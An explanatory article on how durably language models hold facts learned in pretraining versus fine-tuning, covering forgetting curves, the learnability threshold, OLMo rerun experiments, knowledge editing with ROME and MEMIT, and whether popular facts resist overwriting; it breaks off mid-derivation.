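# How firmly language models hold fine-tuned facts compared with facts from pretraining

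## What does it mean for a language model to hold a fact firmly?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute those probabilities. A model holds the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle if its weights make "Seattle" the likely continuation after a question about which city the tower is in, or after a sentence that should be completed with that city. The model has no separate entry for the fact, as a database would.

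A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, its first and longest stage of training, on a huge general collection of text. It learns others later in fine-tuning, which is shorter and meant to update the model, teach it a specialist field or, in research, plant a claim that nobody had ever written down. The model may answer direct questions about both kinds of fact equally well, but the facts may still differ in how long they last, how easily a rival claim displaces them and how well the model recalls them when a question takes an unfamiliar form.

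### How each method writes a fact into the weights

Pretraining works by next-token prediction over a very large general corpus. At each step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the actual tokens more probable, with the learning rate scaling the shift. Nobody labels any sentence as a fact; the model learns the Space Needle's location because many texts mention it and the resulting weight changes add up. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, observed this process by inserting passages about invented entities into the pretraining data of OLMo, an open model whose intermediate versions are public. Each encounter raised the probability of the fact, and later training steps reversed part of the gain.

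Continued pretraining applies the pretraining procedure to an already pretrained model, using new raw documents that are domain-specific or more recent (*Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models*, 2025). Fine-tuning is shorter and uses a narrower set of texts, often question-answer pairs. For example, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) used up to 20 billion tokens for continued pretraining and datasets of 73 million and 103 million tokens for fine-tuning. But the terms are used loosely. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) treats "unsupervised fine-tuning" as another name for continued pretraining. It also warns that training on question-answer pairs can mix new knowledge with practice in the answer format, so a better score afterwards doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned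 any facts.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper way to fine-tune. It freezes each original weight matrix and trains a small addition to it:

W_new = W_old + γAB

Here A and B are two thin matrices and γ is a scaling constant. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, A and B together contain about 131,000 numbers, against 16.8 million in the original. The new fact has to fit into A and B. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learned less than full training but also forgot less. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, full training of Llama-2-7B reached 0.263 on a coding test, and the best LoRA run reached 0.224. On three general reasoning tests, LoRA kept an average of 0.617, while full training fell to 0.545. These tests measure skills, so the trade-off may apply only partly to single facts.

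Knowledge editing needs no training corpus. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which treats one matrix in a middle layer as a lookup table from keys to values. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME first computes the key, which is the average internal vector that the name "Space Needle" produces across a set of short random contexts. It then searches for a value vector that makes "Paris" the probable answer. It changes the matrix so that the key maps exactly to the new value, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. MEMIT, a successor from the same group, makes many such edits at once.

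Synthetic document fine-tuning, at the other extreme, imitates pretraining. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a chosen claim is true. A language model then invented document types (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), drafted documents of each type and revised them. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with LoRA on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They included the web pages and put a tag in front of each synthetic document because the fine-tuned model otherwise brought up the planted claim too often when answering unrelated questions.

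### Retention, entrenchment and brittleness

Two facts can help distinguish three kinds of durability. One is the well-known fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) provides the other, which is invented: "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C."

Retention is how much of a learned fact remains after later training on other material. To test it for Zorvathine, a researcher teaches the model the fact, trains it on unrelated facts and then asks about the metal again. O'Neill and colleagues did this with a stream of twenty invented facts. The test for the Space Needle starts with a model that already gives the right city. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, ran this version on a large set of facts that a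 small Qwen model answered reliably. When they fine-tuned it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%. In their experiment, the drop therefore came from learning new facts, and further training alone did little harm.

Severe loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting, a concept that dates from neural network research in the late 1980s. Old and new knowledge share the same weights, so an update that reduces the error on new text can make the model's answers to old questions worse, and nothing in the new text reverses the change. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the earlier training data into the later training. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) reports that replay often remains effective despite its simplicity.

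However, a wrong answer does not prove that the model has lost the fact. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on synthetic biographies, then only on new ones. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed and later partly recovered, even though those facts never reappeared in training.

Entrenchment is a fact's resistance to later training that contradicts it, such as training on the claim that Zorvathine melts only when heated or that the Space Needle stands in Paris. A researcher can count how many exposures it takes before the new answer becomes more probable than the original, and then check whether the original comes back. The test only works for facts the model held in the first place. Meng and colleagues built a set of false statements to replace true ones, but GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, already gave the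 false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22% of cases before any edit, so those cases provide no evidence about entrenchment.

Brittleness is failure when the wording, the task or the pressure on the model changes. For the Space Needle, the researcher might ask which airport is nearest to the tower, or insist that it stands in Portland and see whether the answer changes. For Zorvathine, O'Neill and colleagues asked whether a vessel made of the metal would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. (It would not; the cold would melt it.)

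A fact can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, most known facts survived training on thousands of unrelated new ones, yet ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one in nearly every case Meng and colleagues tried on GPT-2 XL. High retention therefore does not guarantee high entrenchment, at least against a method that targets the fact directly. Brittleness also varies separately, since a model can recite a sentence word for word and still fail to draw even a simple conclusion from it.

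### Measures

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly, but it depends on how answers are graded. O'Neill and colleagues graded each answer twice. Strict grading required the conclusion the question asked for, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that only stated the relevant fact. For the liquid nitrogen question, "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" is correct under lenient grading but not under strict grading. The difference between the two scores measures how often the model states a fact without using it. After training on a repeated statement, the difference was 26 to 28 percentage points.

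Reworded and applied questions can reveal failures that direct questions miss. O'Neill and colleagues used five types of question, covering recall, paraphrase, application, combination with other knowledge, and contrast with the ordinary belief that the fact contradicts. In an earlier study, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-2 XL under a tight limit on how far the weights could move. Afterward, the new false answer was more probable than the true one in 99.1% of cases on the training prompt, but in only 48.7% on paraphrases of it. With ROME, the editing method they introduced, the figure on the same paraphrases was 96.4%. Comparing the probabilities of two answers is a weaker test than checking whether the model produces the new answer unaided.

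Log-probability, the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a piece of text, can detect knowledge too weak to show in the model's answers. It is zero when the model is certain of the text and falls as the text becomes less likely. Chang and colleagues measured it only for the short phrase that contains the fact. O'Neill and colleagues measured it for a whole sentence, so their gains may partly reflect familiarity with the sentence's wording.

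Normalised retention turns such readings into a fraction of what the model originally gained:

retention = (value now − value before learning) / (value just after learning − value before learning)

Suppose the sentence about Zorvathine has a log-probability of −12 before the model learns it, −4 just afterwards and −7 after later training. Retention is then (−7 + 12) / (−4 + 12) = 5/8, or about 63%. Retention is 1 if the whole gain remains and 0 if none of it does. The result depends heavily on the scale. As plain probabilities, the same three readings are roughly 0.000006, 0.018 and 0.0009, and the formula gives 5%. O'Neill and colleagues used log-probabilities when they reported that facts for which the model failed every question kept a median of 69% of their gain. This is good evidence that the model retains a trace of those facts, but much weaker evidence that it is close to answering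 the questions correctly.

The formula also gives misleading results when the original gain was tiny. A fact that gained 0.1 and later drifted up by another 0.2 would have 300% retention. Chang and colleagues removed outliers for this reason, and O'Neill and colleagues kept only facts whose log-probability had risen by more than 0.05.

A more basic difficulty with the Space Needle is that its "value before learning" belongs to an early stage of pretraining, from which few developers publish models. Researchers therefore usually compare a pretrained fact's accuracy before and after the later training, as Kaplan and colleagues did. This is a sensible measure, but it is not the quantity the formula gives for Zorvathine.

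### Why a raw comparison cannot single out the training stage

Suppose a model learned in pretraining that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and in fine-tuning what Zorvathine does in the cold. After some further training, it still recalls the first fact but not the second. The two facts differed in many ways besides the stage at which the model learned them, so this result alone would not show that pretraining stores facts more firmly than fine-tuning.

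| Factor | Famous fact from pretraining | Typical fine-tuned fact in an experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of exposures | Many, usually uncounted | Few, and counted |
| Variety of wording | Many authors and kinds of text | One sentence, or paraphrases from one generator |
| Time since last exposure | Mentions recur throughout pretraining | One burst, then none |
| Learning rate | Follows the pretraining schedule | Chosen by the experimenter |
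| Truth | Usually true | Often invented or false |
| Conflict with what the model holds | Usually little | Often deliberate |

Several of these factors plausibly affect durability on their own. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency in the corpus strongly predicts whether OLMo recalls it. *LMEnt* (2025) cautions that frequency alone does not explain what a model learns and forgets, because when a fact is introduced and how texts mention it may confound the relation. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that models tend to forget a fact sooner when they saw it repeated in identical text than in paraphrases.

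Learning rate complicates comparisons because it affects both how strongly a model learns a fact and how much each later update disturbs it. O'Neill and colleagues used 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, choosing the full fine-tuning rate so that the two methods started from similar accuracy. They did not control the total size of the weight change, which was larger for 24 steps on one repeated sentence than for 24 steps on varied examples. They acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference in retention.

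A planted claim can be false without contradicting anything in the model's training data. Slocum and colleagues planted the false claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. The model's training data ended before that date and contained nothing to contradict the claim. They also planted the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which contradicts all the physics in the corpus. Zorvathine falls between these cases, since no text mentions the metal but many state that metals melt when heated.

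Unequal starting strength can by itself produce a difference in accuracy. Suppose the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 6 units of log-probability for the Space Needle and by 1 unit for Zorvathine, and later training reduces both leads by 2 units. The model now gets Zorvathine wrong and the Space Needle right, although both facts lost the same amount. Unequal starting strength could also hide a real effect of training stage if the fine-tuned fact was learned more recently or repeated more often in training.

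Experiments that change one factor and hold the rest fixed help here. Chang and colleagues inserted their invented passages during pretraining, at most ten times each, and the model's memory of them still faded, so learning a fact during pretraining does not by itself make it permanent. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they had seen material from a later training stage early on. The paired models performed about equally well right after that stage but differed substantially after the next one. The paper measured performance on a whole domain of text, so whether single facts behave the same way needs a separate test. Synthetic document fine-tuning gives a late fact thousands of exposures in varied wording. If such a fact still proves weaker than a pretrained one, scarce or repetitive exposure becomes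 a much less likely explanation.

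## How does a fact build up and fade during pretraining?

During pretraining, a model is trained on most facts more than once, with a lot of other text in between. Chang and colleagues (2024) studied how much a single exposure adds to a model's knowledge of a fact and how much of that gain remains by the next exposure. They proposed that a fact accumulates in a model only if its exposures follow each other closely enough.

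The researchers used GPT-4 to write the 120 invented passages, including one about a government of Mars under a statesman called Zorgon. They resumed OLMo's pretraining from checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) that had trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and mixed the passages into the training data. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical wording, once every 100 steps. Another forty followed the same schedule with a new paraphrase each time, and the last forty appeared only once. The model then trained on ordinary text for about 1,500 more steps of roughly 4 million tokens each.

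Each passage came with fifteen test sentences that were missing their final phrase. Five were sentences from the passage, five were rewordings, and five required the model to combine several statements from the passage. After every training step, the researchers recorded the log-probability of the missing phrase.

### Gains, losses and the forgetting curve

The model lost only part of each gain within 100 steps, so each new jump in log-probability started from a higher level than the one before. The jumps were largest for copied sentences and smallest for sentences that combined statements. The first exposure added the most, and later exposures added roughly equal amounts.

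A model with 7 billion weights learned more from each exposure to a new fact than one with 1 billion. But a checkpoint that had seen 1.5 trillion tokens learned no more per exposure than one that had seen 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help mainly because they contain more facts and repeat them more often.

To describe the losses, they plotted retention against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last exposure. The points fell close to a straight line:

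retention at t₂ ≈ retention at t₁ − a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

They call this a power law, but a straight line against log time is logarithmic decay. The logarithm is probably base 10, because only that base gives sensible token counts elsewhere in the paper. The constant a is the share of the original gain that the model loses with each tenfold increase in elapsed time. At the 500-billion-token checkpoint, a was 0.25 for copied sentences after identical exposures. On that line, about 85% of the gain remains after 10 steps, 60% after 100 and 35% after 1,000.

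The constants for the larger model were as follows, with higher numbers meaning faster forgetting:

| Tokens seen before the test | Test sentence | Identical exposures | Paraphrased exposures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 170 billion | Copied | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| | Reworded | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| | Combined | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 500 billion | Copied | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| | Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| | Combined | 0.20 | 0.15 |
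| 1.5 trillion | Copied | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| | Reworded | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| | Combined | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The model gained more from identical text at first but also lost those gains faster, and by step 2,000 the two groups of passages were at a similar level. Paraphrased passages faded more slowly in seven of the nine rows, but in the smaller model at 500 billion tokens they faded slightly faster on the copied and reworded sentences.

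Forgetting also looks slower at the last checkpoint because the updates there are smaller. Pretraining schedules lower the learning rate over time, and it had fallen from 0.000280 at the earliest checkpoint to 0.000101 at the last. When Chang and colleagues trained all three checkpoints at the same constant rate, the constants for copied sentences after identical exposures were 0.29, 0.30 and 0.35, so the more mature model no longer held new facts better.

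### The learnability threshold

If the line continues downward, the gain eventually reaches zero. For copied sentences at the middle checkpoint, after identical exposures, Chang and colleagues put that point at about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. If the model sees a fact less often than that, each exposure starts from nothing, and the fact never builds up however long training goes on. The researchers call the longest interval between exposures that still lets a fact build up the learnability threshold. They propose that it explains why models answer well about famous things and badly about obscure ones.

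The threshold depends heavily on batch size, the amount of text the model processes in each step. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size to a sixteenth, their estimate for the same sentences fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Measured in steps, it fell less, from about 25,000 to about 11,000. Fine-tuning usually uses much smaller batches than pretraining, so batch size alone could make a fine-tuned fact fade sooner, regardless of how late the model learned it.

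The evidence for a threshold is weaker than the evidence for the jumps and losses. The researchers observed about 1,500 steps after the last exposure and extended a straight line to 25,000. Such a line always reaches zero eventually, so it would give a threshold even if the real curve flattened out and never reached zero. They say that the true threshold may differ from these estimates and probably varies with how many related or conflicting facts the data contains. They also didn't test whether the model would state any of the facts in its own output. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reused the design in a much longer pretraining run and tested the model with factual questions about the invented entities.

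*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that a gain can disappear completely. A small model with 124 million weights scored better on benchmark questions included in its training data than on comparable unseen ones, but this advantage disappeared after enough further training on fresh text. Earlier studies had found that forgetting levels off, which the paper attributes to many of them repeating the same data instead of supplying new text. Because the experiment measured accuracy, a trace too weak to change any answer could have survived.

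Results from continued pretraining only partly fit the threshold. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models showed almost no lasting gain on rarely mentioned entities and never acquired several of them, roughly as expected from the threshold. But their knowledge of frequently mentioned entities rose and fell in cycles and didn't settle at a higher level. The models trained repeatedly on the same documents, and the main reported runs used LoRA, so the instability may come from the training method. Still, the result suggests that frequent exposure isn't always enough to produce a lasting gain.

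### A controlled rerun of OLMo 2

An experiment from October 2026, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), followed single exposures for much longer and with a better control. It used OLMo 2 1B, a later model in the same open family. That model was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and then went through mid-training, a final stage of 50 billion tokens during which the learning rate falls steadily to zero. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, has published the data, its exact order and the resulting checkpoints. The experiment reran all 23,852 updates (training steps) of mid-training with some documents swapped in. The control was the institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order apart from those documents.

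The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. The two documents in a pair were similar in source, length and how predictable the model had found them beforehand. A coin flip decided which one entered training. The effect of exposure is then a difference between two differences:

effect = [L(inserted, rerun) − L(inserted, control)] − [L(partner, rerun) − L(partner, control)]

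L is the average log-probability per token, in nats (natural-log units). The second bracket matters a great deal, since arXiv papers that never entered training still gained 0.0421 nats per token, apparently because the model had seen other arXiv papers. A single insertion added only 0.0232 on top of that. Chang and colleagues had no matched passages for comparison, so the gains they measured may include some general familiarity with the style of the inserted passages.

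Over the 4,832 pairs of new documents that the model could see only once, the average effect was 0.0221 nats, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The study aimed to find out whether an outsider can tell which documents a model trained on, so it measured the likelihood of whole documents and did not test whether the model could recall facts from them.

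For arXiv papers, Banaei and colleagues also varied the number of copies:

| Copies | Effect (nats per token) | Effect per copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 0.021 |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 0.023 |

The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, with no sign of diminishing returns up to 32. This is good evidence for the first half of Chang and colleagues' account, that exposures add up.

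#### Why the final checkpoint hid the forgetting

Over some 45 billion tokens of mid-training, documents inserted early lost most of their effect on the model. The researchers scored every document at 24 checkpoints and found that those inserted in the first 4,000 updates had kept at most 21% of their peak measured effect, while those inserted after update 20,000 had kept 82%. Scores from the end of mid-training alone would not have revealed this loss, because a document inserted near the start had about as large an effect by then as one inserted near the end.

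The early documents had also started from a peak about four times as high, 0.0843 nats against 0.0217, because the learning rate was higher when the model saw them. Multiplying each peak by its surviving share gives 0.0177 nats for the early documents and 0.0178 for the later ones, so both groups kept almost the same gain. This match depends on the particular learning-rate schedule, and Banaei and colleagues warn against expecting it under another. They also can't fully separate the effect of the learning rate from that of a document's position in the data, though Chang and colleagues' constant-rate test also suggests that the learning rate matters.

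Anyone who looks only at a finished model could miss forgetting on this scale. This affects any comparison of facts learned at different points in training, including the one based on the Hubble models, which Wei and colleagues trained from scratch with passages inserted at different times.

Pooled over all insertion times, documents kept 68% of their peak after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These percentages are upper bounds, because the first checkpoint after an insertion came on average 495 updates later, when the steepest part of the decline was already over. That delay could explain why the decline looks slower than in Chang and colleagues' curve.

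Starting Chang and colleagues' line at 495 steps as well allows a rough comparison. Their line for copied sentences after identical exposures then predicts 72%, 41% and 15% at the midpoints of the three intervals, which is surprisingly close. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the models, batch sizes and measures all differ, and the line for paraphrased exposures would have predicted 77%, 51% and 29%. Still, it makes the long extrapolation behind the threshold seem less doubtful than it did in 2024.

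#### Four copies packed together

In one group of 60 pairs, all four copies of a document fell within 1% of the run, or about 240 updates. These packed copies had an effect of 0.0757 nats, compared with 0.0802 for four copies spread over the run. People usually remember material better when they spread out their practice (the spacing effect), which is a reason to expect packed copies to do worse.

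Banaei and colleagues don't compare the packed and spread pairs. If the packed pairs varied as much as the spread ones, the standard error of the difference would be around 0.009 nats, twice the difference. So the data show no clear disadvantage to packing, although a modest one could easily go undetected in a group this small.

The falling learning rate may explain the result. If every copy leaves about 0.02 nats at the end regardless of when the model saw it, four copies leave about 0.08 nats in any arrangement. Under a constant learning rate, a burst of exposures early in training should fade more than the same number spread through to the end. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about a fact that a model learns in one burst of fine-tuning and then doesn't see again during long further training.

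#### After post-training

Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the institute's full post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Fine-tuning on example conversations reduced the average effect to 70% of its earlier value. The effect recovered to 90% after training on human-style preferences between answers. It was 89% after two rounds of reinforcement learning, the stage that corresponds to the released assistant.

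This loss is much smaller than the one during mid-training. Lower learning rates are a likely reason. Mid-training began at about 0.00007, while fine-tuning peaked at 0.00003 and the later stages used far lower rates. The part of the gain that remained when post-training began had also already survived a good deal of further training.

The 89% is an average, and we can't assume that a typical document kept that share of its effect. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32, so many of the documents with the strongest traces afterwards did not have the strongest traces before.

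### An illustration of accumulation

The surviving shares from the rerun roughly show how much the interval between exposures matters. Suppose one fact appears every 1,000 updates and another every 15,000, starting at the same update. Suppose also that each exposure adds one unit, and that each unit fades separately along the measured curve. We can then compare how much of each fact remains after 15,000 updates, just before both are due to appear again.

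The rare fact has had one exposure, of which 0.19 units remain. The frequent fact has had fifteen, between 1,000 and 15,000 updates ago. The two most recent contribute 0.68 units each, the three from 4,000 to 6,000 updates ago contribute 0.39 each, and the four oldest contribute 0.19 each, for a subtotal of 3.29. The study gives no figures for the other six, but if the curve falls steadily, their values lie between those of the nearest ages with figures, which puts the total between 4.6 and 5.9 units. The frequent fact's trace is therefore 24 to 31 times as strong as the rare fact's. This is more than the fifteenfold difference in exposures because most of the frequent fact's exposures are more recent than the rare fact's.

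One could also assume that the whole trace fades together, losing the same share in every interval between exposures. If a share r survives each interval, the amount left just before the next exposure levels off at r / (1 − r). This is about 2.1 units for the frequent fact and 0.23 for the rare one, a ratio of about nine.

Both results are only illustrations. They rest on the likelihood of documents that the model saw once, they don't account for the shrinking peaks, and the figure for the longest gaps comes only from documents inserted in the first half of the run. But the second version suggests a softer form of the learnability threshold. A model can remain unable to recall a rare fact even if the fact doesn't fade completely between exposures. If the fact's trace levels off at a quarter of a unit and the model needs two units before it can give the answer, further training at the same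 rate of exposure won't help.

### Recognition comes before recall

There doesn't seem to be a fixed likelihood that a fact must reach before a model can answer questions about it. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, a small Llama model trained on the same documents 100 times. The likelihood it gave the text rose steadily and then levelled off, while its factual recall peaked between the third and fifth pass and then collapsed. O'Neill and colleagues similarly found that a model could no longer correctly answer questions about facts that had kept most of their likelihood gain. It usually answered with the fact it had learned last.

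The shape of the learning curve also depends on the test. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into pretraining and found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The straight line in the OLMo 2 rerun is consistent with this, because that experiment stopped at 32 copies and used a measure with much more room to grow. So the likelihood a model assigns to a fact can start rising long before its answers improve, and can keep rising long after they stop improving.

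Multiple-choice questions test recognition, because the correct answer is on the page, while open questions test recall. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested 230 real facts at 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, 100 of which were from pretraining. They used six formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, a fact that the model could retrieve in one format was not available in another format that it had learned to handle. This should not happen if the model keeps one copy of each fact for every purpose.

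The direction of transfer between formats also mattered. Of the facts the model could already produce in an open format, 40% to 90% were available on time in another format, depending on the pair of formats. For facts it had only recognised, the range was 3% to 42%. Both ranges exclude true-or-false statements as the second format, where the rates were higher. The experiment used well-known facts, such as capital cities and the instruments famous musicians play, so it can't show what happens to obscure ones.

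Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, controlled exposure by fine-tuning eight open models on 150 invented facts, each in ten wordings. Every model could recognize whether a proposed answer was correct before it could recall the answer itself. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. The likelihood the models assigned to the original sentences fell along with recall, unlike in O'Neill and colleagues' work, so how well likelihood indicates recall can vary by setting.

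Elhelo and colleagues found that true-or-false judgement emerged late in pretraining, which seems to conflict with this. The two studies probably measured different things. A model early in pretraining has not yet learned to handle true-or-false questions at all, whereas Davidson and colleagues started with models that already could, and timed only the new facts.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has run their test at the scale of pretraining, so they instead asked commercial models about events with different amounts of web coverage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score half the time, but it accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. It did better on share prices, which get more coverage, and worse on lottery numbers, which get little. This order is what one would expect if recall needs more exposures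 than recognition, although coverage is only a guess at what the model saw in training.

All this makes it harder to use the learnability threshold to explain why models do badly on obscure facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The models had stored both kinds at rates only about 5 percentage points apart, but the gap in recalling the stored facts without step-by-step reasoning was far larger. For facts like these, models fail mostly because they can't retrieve what they have stored. But facts on Wikipedia may well recur often enough to clear the threshold, so the comparison doesn't show what happens to facts that appear only once or twice in the whole corpus.

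## Are popular facts harder to overwrite?

Most of the evidence suggests that popular facts are harder to replace directly, as one would expect if repeated exposure during pretraining strengthens a fact's trace in the model. For example, it should take more training to make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris than to make it say the same of an obscure water tower. The difference appears mainly when the model is tested on wording that the edit or training did not use. There is little evidence on whether popular facts also hold up better when a model is later trained on other facts, and some of it suggests the opposite.

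### Measures of popularity

Few developers publish their pretraining data, and even with the data in hand it is hard to count how often a corpus states a particular fact. Researchers therefore use substitutes:

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page views | Visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, usually in one month | How often texts state this particular fact about the subject |
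| Links | Connections between the subject and other entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts | How often anyone writes about those connections |
| In-degree | Facts in a database that point to the same answer | The subject, which may be obscure even if the answer is famous |
| Two-hop paths | Routes through the database from subject to answer by way of one other entry | Text altogether |
| Co-occurrence | Passages or documents that mention both subject and answer | Whether the passage actually states the fact |

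Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer. They found correlational and causal evidence that models answer more accurately when there are more such documents. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, instead used page views of the question's subject, which are publicly available and became the standard measure. But page views can be a poor guide to how often texts state a particular fact about a popular subject, such as who the Space Needle's structural engineer was.

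*LMEnt* compared these measures using models trained only on English Wikipedia, with every passage labelled by the entities it mentions. Accuracy tracked the number of passages mentioning both subject and answer more closely than it tracked page views or counts of either entity alone. The labels matter because plain text search gives unreliable counts. "Buffalo" can be a city, a football team or an animal, and a passage may call the team "the Bills" or "they". In a case-insensitive search for all of an entity's known names, the share of retrieved passages about the right entity fell as low as 27%, while with the labelled index it stayed above 97%.

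Popularity doesn't guarantee that a model can recall a fact. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), GPT-4 correctly answered only 48% of open-domain questions about the most popular group of entities.

### Tests of direct replacement

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, edited facts with ROME and MEMIT, the methods that write a new answer directly into chosen weights. They used CounterFact, the set of false replacements that Meng and colleagues built, and made one edit at a time. They then grouped the facts by page views, Wikidata links and two-hop paths. (The paper calls the last of these "co-occurrence", but it counts database paths, not passages of text.)

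On the exact prompt used for the edit, success declined slightly as popularity rose but stayed high at every level. It fell much further on rewordings of the prompt. For the most popular facts, ROME's success on rewordings was about 14 points below its average when the researchers grouped facts by page views, 21 points when they grouped them by links, and 9 points by paths. MEMIT's gaps were 11, 13 and 7 points, in the same order.

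Some of these edits did not overwrite anything, because the model didn't know the original fact. Llama 2 7B, the study's main model, completed 32% of the unedited prompts correctly, or 57% when the prompt included instructions and examples. Before any edit, the original answer was no more probable than the false one for 15% or 16% of the facts (the paper gives both figures). The correlation between popularity and recall was weak, mostly 0.1 to 0.3. If the less popular groups contained more unknown facts, part of the trend reflects the difference between overwriting a fact and teaching a new one.

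When an edited model failed to give the new answer to a reworded prompt, it usually didn't give the old one either. Over the whole set, models edited with ROME gave the new answer on 74.7% of rewordings, the old one on 2.2%, and neither on about 23%. The 2.2% may understate the old answer's strength, since even the unedited model often continued these prompts without naming it. Still, the drop for popular facts could partly occur because prompts about famous subjects have many other likely continuations.

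The same analysis suggests that published success rates overstate how well editing works. Entities in the editing benchmarks typically had 100 to 1,000 page views a month, while those in common question-answering datasets had 10,000 to 100,000. If edits generalize less well for popular facts, they will work less well on the facts people ask about than on the benchmarks.

*LMEnt* counts exposure more cleanly, but it tests resistance to a false statement in the prompt, without changing any weights. It gave a model with 1 billion weights prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether the model continued with "Rome". It tried up to 50 false answers per question, each of the right type and mentioned alongside the subject somewhere in the corpus.

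The false statement succeeded less often when the subject and the original answer had appeared together in at least 100 training steps rather than ten or fewer. It succeeded more often when the false answer had rarely appeared with the subject, though this effect was smaller. Resistance developed during pretraining. At the first checkpoint the false statement succeeded 58% to 78% of the time, but after roughly one pass through the corpus the model's strongest associations had become hard to change. Facts were easier to change at the end of training if the model had switched between right and wrong answers on them earlier.

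The experiment included questions as long as at least one checkpoint had answered them correctly, so any given checkpoint may not have known some of the rare facts. More importantly, the experiment measures how a stored fact competes with a statement in the prompt, not how much training it would take to replace the fact in the weights.

### Why the old answer can survive outside the trained wording

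The simplest explanation for Ma and colleagues' result is that a well-known answer starts with a larger lead. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a famous question a probability of 0.9 and the intended replacement 0.001. For an obscure fact, suppose the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.02. The log-odds margin measures the old answer's lead:

margin = ln(p_old / p_new)

This is ln(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 6.8 for the famous fact and ln(0.4 / 0.02) ≈ 3.0 for the obscure one.

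Fine-tuning on the replacement lowers the cross-entropy loss, L = −ln p_new. The model computes its probabilities from a score for each possible answer, called a logit. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit zᵢ of answer i is:

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 for the new answer and 0 for every other answer. A training step therefore raises the new answer's logit in proportion to 1 − p_new and lowers the old answer's in proportion to p_old. The margin is the difference between these two logits. If training could adjust the logits directly with step size η, each step would reduce the margin by:

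η(1 − p_new + p_old)

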